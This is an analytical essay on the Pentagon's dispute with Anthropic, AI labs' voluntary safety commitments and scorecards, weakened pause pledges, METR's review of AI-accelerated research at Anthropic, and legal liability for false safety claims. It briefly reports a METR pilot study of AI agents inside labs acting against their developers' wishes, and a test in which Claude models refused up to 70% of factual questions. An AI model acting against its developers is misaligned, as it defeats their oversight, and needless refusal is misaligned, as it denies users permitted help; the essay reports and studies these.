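Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute filed a brief supporting the Pentagon. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepted that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but he objected to the uncertainty created when a supplier the military depends on "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology".

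This is a good reason to choose another supplier, but a weaker one for a supply chain designation, because the Pentagon could have ended the relationship under its normal purchasing rules. Lawfare also argued that the government "doesn't need extraordinary powers to break up with a vendor". The Pentagon replied that the normal rules would not keep Claude out of products supplied by its other contractors. Lin was unconvinced, partly because Michael's memorandum hadn't mentioned this problem. But the problem is real for a customer that got Claude through Palantir.

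### What the rulings mean for other labs' promises

Together, the two rulings leave the Pentagon with fewer penalties than it claimed in February, but still with some serious ones:

| Penalty for a lab that insists on limits | Can the Pentagon use it after the rulings? |
|---|---|
| Buying from another lab | Yes, as Lin accepted |
| Excluding the lab under the 2018 law, including as a subcontractor | Yes, unless the full D.C. Circuit or the Supreme Court disagrees |
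| Designating the lab under the older law | Not on the evidence it had against Anthropic |
| Barring its contractors from all business with the lab | No, and the government concedes that it had no legal authority for this |

A lab that keeps a limit now risks more than the contract in dispute, so keeping one would be stronger evidence of sincerity than before, but labs are also less likely to do it. Lin thought the government had made a public example of Anthropic, presumably for other AI companies and defense contractors to see.

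It is hard to tell how much the government's punishment of one lab has influenced other labs. Every lab known to have made a classified deal since then has accepted some version of "all lawful uses". But xAI had agreed to that before the punishment, and Google may have wanted the business anyway.

The threat is probably greater for companies that sell the military other products besides AI. Hegseth's letter covered products from Anthropic and its subsidiaries and affiliates. A similar letter about Google could affect its cloud business. xAI belongs to SpaceX, which launches military satellites. A court might not let a designation over AI models extend to rockets, but SpaceX's managers would have to consider the risk before xAI refused any Pentagon request. OpenAI has fewer other products to protect, so it is in a better position to insist on its limits.

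The D.C. Circuit's ruling poses a different problem for OpenAI, whose safety stack includes a model trained to refuse forbidden uses. If training a model to behave a certain way can count as manipulating it, the Pentagon could one day call those refusals a supply chain risk. The Pentagon agreed that OpenAI could build the stack, so it is unlikely to do this while it is satisfied with the arrangement. It would be more likely to do so in a dispute, when OpenAI would most need its safeguards to hold.

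The same is true of OpenAI's right to end the contract. If OpenAI withdrew because it believed the Pentagon had crossed a red line, the Pentagon could say it can't depend on a supplier willing to leave in the middle of an operation. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that supported Anthropic in court, has warned about this uncertainty. Its *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) argues that contractors now know less about what might get them excluded.

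A lab can reduce the risk by insisting on its limits before the military depends on its model. Google left a Pentagon contest to build drone swarms in February, and no one designated it a supply chain risk. But refusing a project at the start only keeps the lab's own model out of that project. A lab that wants to both supply the military and restrain it has to be willing to refuse later, when the consequences for the lab are worst.

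### Could Congress set the limits instead?

If Congress banned a use, an "all lawful uses" clause would no longer allow it. The ban would apply to every supplier's model, so the Pentagon could not avoid it by switching labs, and no lab would have to risk exclusion by refusing that use. This would also answer the Pentagon's complaint about "unelected tech executives", because elected officials would set the limit.

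The Senate's defense bill, whose prospects were uncertain in July, would write the weapons directive's standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, which would stop Hegseth from dropping it on his own. But the standard doesn't require a person to approve each strike, so the bill would not enact Anthropic's limit on lethal autonomous warfare.

On surveillance, the closest model is the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act. It would have stopped law enforcement and intelligence agencies from buying certain personal data, such as phone locations, that they would otherwise need a court order to obtain. The House passed it 219 to 199 in April 2024, but the Senate never voted on it. It addresses the purchases that most worried Anthropic, though it might not cover military commands that are not intelligence agencies, such as the one that bought location data from a Muslim prayer app.

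A law would give inspectors general and congressional committees a clear rule to enforce, and they can demand records that a lab, as a supplier, has no right to read. It would not make secret violations easier for the lab itself to detect.

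## Do the labs keep the safety promises they make outside defence?

The leading labs have mostly kept their promises to test their models and publish the results. But they have weakened the promise that could hurt them most, which was to stop if their safeguards fell behind. Anthropic and OpenAI have both done this, so neither has a clean record when it criticizes the other's Pentagon terms. Google's record is a little weaker than theirs, and xAI's is much weaker.

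### What 16 companies promised the White House

In 2023, 15 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them in 2024. Among other things, they promised to look for dangers in their models before release, report what the models can and can't do, and protect the models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. The White House set up no way to check whether the companies kept their promises.

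*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* turns the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company pays outsiders who report flaws. It counts only evidence that the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024, not leaks or news reports. Two of the four researchers separately answered every question for every company, 480 in all. They disagreed on about a quarter, which the whole team settled by discussion.

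OpenAI came first with 25 points out of 30 (83%), followed by Anthropic with 24 (80%) and Google with 23 (77%). The average was 53%. Palantir got 11 points and Apple came last with 4. xAI had not signed. The order of the top three means little, because one point separates each lab from the next and the two scorers initially disagreed on about seven questions per company.

The companies did worst at protecting model weights, averaging 17%, with 11 of the 16 scoring zero. (The paper also gives a figure of 22.9%, which is impossible if 11 companies scored zero and none got full marks.) They also did badly at encouraging outsiders to report flaws, averaging 34%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing safety information with the government, but neither could show, as Google could, that it gave its trust and safety team enough resources or authority.

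A zero means that the researchers found no public proof, so a company may have kept a promise without disclosing it. Labs have a good reason, for example, to be vague about how they guard their model weights. Scores can also be too generous. Meta got a point for working with child protection groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

### The July 2026 scorecard

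A newer assessment, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), relies less on what the companies chose to publish. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. The institute is a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology.

| | White House commitments, end of 2024 | Overall grade, July 2026 | Safety frameworks | Governance | Information sharing |
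|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | C+ | B- | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | C | C+ | C | B- |
| Google | 77% | C | C | C- | B- |
| xAI | Did not sign | F | D | F | D |

No company scored higher than Anthropic, which got a C+. OpenAI had fallen from C+ since the previous winter, and xAI from D to F. The reviewers found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team. xAI has published thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but it has no procedure linking those thresholds to decisions about releasing a model.

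The reviewers also thought that reassuring public messages from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match how their companies behaved in business or on legislation. They did not include Anthropic in this criticism, which is close to an accusation of safety-washing.

The grades depend on how much weight each expert chose to give each piece of evidence. The institute keeps the individual grades secret, so outsiders can't tell how much the experts disagreed. Some indicators, such as whether a company answered the institute's survey, also reflect the institute's own priorities, and xAI did not answer. But Anthropic scored higher than xAI in all six areas the experts graded, so a few debatable indicators can't explain the gap.

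### Late paperwork at xAI and Google

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, xAI and other labs promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025. xAI published a draft on time, but it applied only to future models. The company said it would finish the framework within three months, missed that deadline, and published it in August. By then it had released Grok 4 without a system card.

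Google released an early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. It had promised the White House it would publish safety reports for all significant new public releases. Google called the release experimental, which is a weak excuse because the public could already use the model.

Google has since been more open to outside evaluators than xAI. In early 2026 Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, but not xAI, took part in a pilot study of whether AI agents inside the labs might act against their developers' wishes. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran the study and described it in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

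### The promise to stop

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to stop training or releasing more capable models if it could not make them safe enough. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally.

According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69*, Anthropic reasoned that a lab that paused alone would fall behind other developers and do little to reduce the overall risk. That may well be true, but the objection was foreseeable in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise and used it to distinguish itself from its competitors. In an article on the AI Now Institute's website, Heidy Khlaaf said the company was dropping the "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself.

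A lab can be sincere about one limit but not another. In February, Anthropic risked billions of dollars to keep its two limits on military use, but it also gave up a pledge that might have made it lose the lead in AI. Its refusal of the Pentagon's terms is therefore poor evidence of how it would behave if safety required falling behind OpenAI.

OpenAI had loosened its own policy ten months earlier. In April 2025 it added a provision to its Preparedness Framework, which covers its models' most dangerous capabilities. The provision allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another lab releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm.

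The provision is sensible in one respect, because strict filters on ChatGPT protect fewer people if anyone can already get help with a biological weapon from a competitor's model. But it also lets the least careful lab influence every other lab's standards. If one company releases a dangerous model with no filters, OpenAI could relax its requirements slightly and release a model under them, and another lab with a similar provision could treat that release as a reason to relax its own. Both labs would have followed their policies, but the public would have less protection than either originally promised. The Center for AI Safety described a similar "vicious cycle", in which looser commitments speed up AI development and the faster race encourages labs to loosen them further.

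OpenAI must announce any adjustment, which at least gives outsiders something to check. The rest depends on OpenAI's own judgment, and its leaders can override the internal group that advises on safety. The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to remove that power.

The institute's reviewers say Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause, and complained of a "moving goalpost". They could not tell which body inside Google, if any, could stop a release without its executives' approval. xAI had less of a commitment to weaken, since its thresholds never controlled its releases.

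By the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind had all said they would support a pause under some conditions. These required several well-funded companies in different countries, including the United States and China, to stop at the same time on terms that others could verify. The proposals did not define what would start or end a pause. A lab is unlikely to break such a promise because it may never have to act on it.

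### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November, a day before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories declared that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and accused it of using "safety branding" to attract investors, employees and the public while weakening its pledges. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the signatories included safety researchers, open-source advocates and people who want AI built as fast as possible.

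CAIS made three charges:

- **Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while racing to build it.** This is a fair description. Amodei's answer, quoted by Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, is that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. People can reasonably reject that strategy, but pursuing it openly isn't deception. CAIS has a better point about marketing, since it says Anthropic presents the same dangerous technology to investors as a core advantage.
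- **Anthropic weakened its safety policy in February.** It did. The signatories' claim that it did so "quietly" is harder to defend, because Anthropic published the new policy and the press covered the change.
- **Anthropic lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.** Its record is mixed. In 2024 it asked for changes that softened a California bill, which the governor later vetoed. In 2025 it publicly supported the narrower bill that became law.

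The signatories include Nobel laureates, novelists and a former prime minister of Nepal. Most have no inside knowledge of Anthropic, so their signatures show how widely people distrust the company but add little evidence about its safeguards. The signatories also include Dan Hendrycks, who runs CAIS and had advised Anthropic's competitor xAI on safety, and Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded xAI. The timing, like that of Altman's remarks about Anthropic on the same day, was likely to attract investors' attention.

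Two leaders of the Future of Life Institute signed, as did David Krueger, one of the seven experts behind its scorecard. They were not necessarily contradicting the scorecard, which ranked Anthropic first of nine companies but gave it only a C+.

### A delay of six weeks

Twelve days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

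The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continued during the delay, so a training run that starts in January can use methods its researchers worked out in December. Lifland, who wrote the group's response, called Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but argued that making AI safe would probably take years of slowdown and an international agreement.

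The estimate is a good reason to doubt that the delay will slow the race much. It is less relevant to whether the delay will make this model safer, which was the main stated purpose. Companies had done worst on their White House commitment to protect model weights, and six weeks of security work could be useful even if the rest of the industry doesn't slow down.

The delay is also some evidence of sincerity. After February, Anthropic no longer had to pause when its competitors didn't, but it chose to wait anyway. Outsiders can't confirm, however, that it would otherwise have been ready to start in November, or that it will use the time as Amodei described. They face similar questions about OpenAI's decision to pause some of its work in August.

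In the same essay, Anthropic also committed to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making AI more capable. Amodei had proposed that the industry wait 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that waiting 14 days each time would delay superintelligence by 37 days, compared with 126 days for a 60-day wait. The effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

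In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compared the offer to a driver slowing from 90 kilometers an hour to 85 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. The comparison is harsh, but the 14-day rule improves on the February policy because it is specific enough that an employee or an auditor could tell if Anthropic broke it.

### Two resignations

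In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported that Coxon, who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, said both companies cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety. The criticism is more persuasive because it favors neither company.

By early October, David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. Robinson was well placed to know how OpenAI's test results compared with what it published. But his complaint about culture is hard to check, and it doesn't show that any safety report was false.

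### What METR could see inside Anthropic

Outsiders can judge a lab's safety reports better if an independent reviewer compares them with the lab's internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes such a review, which METR carried out at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, held about 15 interviews and examined data on unreleased models. It took no payment from Anthropic but used free access to Anthropic's models.

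METR estimated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, since very fast progress could leave too little time for safety work. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. The main benchmark gave 1.9 times, but other reasonable ways of analyzing the scores gave results from 1.1 to 2.9.

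The assessment also revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private accounts. In its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compared this with the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but called it "plausible" that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report.

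The public sentence was accurate, since 1.97 is less than two. But a reader would not have guessed how close the estimate was to two, or that Anthropic thought the true figure might already have passed it. Like OpenAI's summary of its surveillance clause, this is a small example of safety-washing.

The number matters because Anthropic's own policy lists a doubling as a warning sign. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had already found that the same section of an earlier report did not adequately support its conclusion, and expected Anthropic to revise it.

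Readers still have to take much of this on trust. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other labs go faster, which is a legitimate worry but also a convenient one for a company about to sell shares. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz suggested in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that Congress subpoena the full report.

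METR had the right to tell readers when a redaction affected its conclusions. Its terms were weaker for a smaller review in October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR's staff saw only Anthropic's internal report for that review, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions.

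An evaluator like METR can check a lab's public claims against the records it is allowed to see. It can learn little about records the lab withholds, and METR did not try the unreleased models itself. Some failures become public only because a lab reports them. In August, Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers for chemical and biological risks that went unnoticed for 11 months, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Findings like these don't show that Anthropic is less honest than labs that disclose less.

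### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's publicly available models, with some of the outer safeguards turned off, and published the results in August.

Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 behaved about as well as Anthropic's own models or better, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy, while its own models answered more but made more mistakes. These results are more believable than the accusations the two companies exchanged six months later, because each company reported some that favored the other.

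Tests like these can show how a model responds to particular prompts, but not whether a company will keep a promise, who can overrule its safety staff, or how its customers use the model. The two labs also chose the tests and could decide what to publish. Neither tested the models that the other supplied for classified work, so the results can't settle OpenAI's later claim that other labs had reduced their guardrails for that work.

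### When is a false safety claim illegal?

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. It also bars them from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models, how they manage those risks, or whether they comply with their own frameworks. A statement made in good faith is exempt if it was reasonable at the time.

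The law is limited in scope and enforcement. It defines a catastrophic risk, roughly, as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. The definition excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so the law would rarely apply to a lab's claims about lawful military use. Only the state's attorney general can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. According to the Chinese-language report *全球史上最大IPO今晚敲钟！诺奖图灵奖得主联名反对* (凤凰网, 2026), Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was nearly $17 billion, which works out to about $1 million every eight minutes.

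The law also does not stop a lab from weakening its framework. But the lab has to publish the change and its reasons within 30 days, which makes it harder to drop a promise secretly.

Securities law could prove much more expensive. Anthropic raised about $81 billion by selling shares to the public in November, 凤凰网 reported. People who bought those shares can sue over an important false statement or misleading omission in the registration documents, without proving that the company meant to deceive anyone. For statements made elsewhere, such as in essays or interviews, investors generally have to prove that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true, and that it caused their losses.

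Google's parent company and SpaceX, which owns xAI, also have public shareholders. OpenAI had not listed its shares at the time of Anthropic's sale, but the general ban on securities fraud also covers private share sales.

The wording of Anthropic's filings became more definite as the sale approached. Its policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", which the company meets if it observes or expects a doubling of progress because of AI. In early November, the company told investors that it "may imminently meet" that threshold. Cotra (2026) argued from METR's findings in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that it already had. On 10 November, Anthropic amended its filing to say it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Outsiders can't tell whether METR, the company's lawyers or new internal data led to the change,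 but investors got a clearer answer than readers of the August report had.

A court can order a company to produce internal documents that it would never show an evaluator, although a case can take years. But securities law protects investors, who may lose nothing when a lab cuts a safeguard. Judges also tend to dismiss vague claims, such as a company's statement that it takes safety seriously, as ordinary promotion. And a lab that announces it is abandoning a promise, as Anthropic did in February, has not misled anyone about it.
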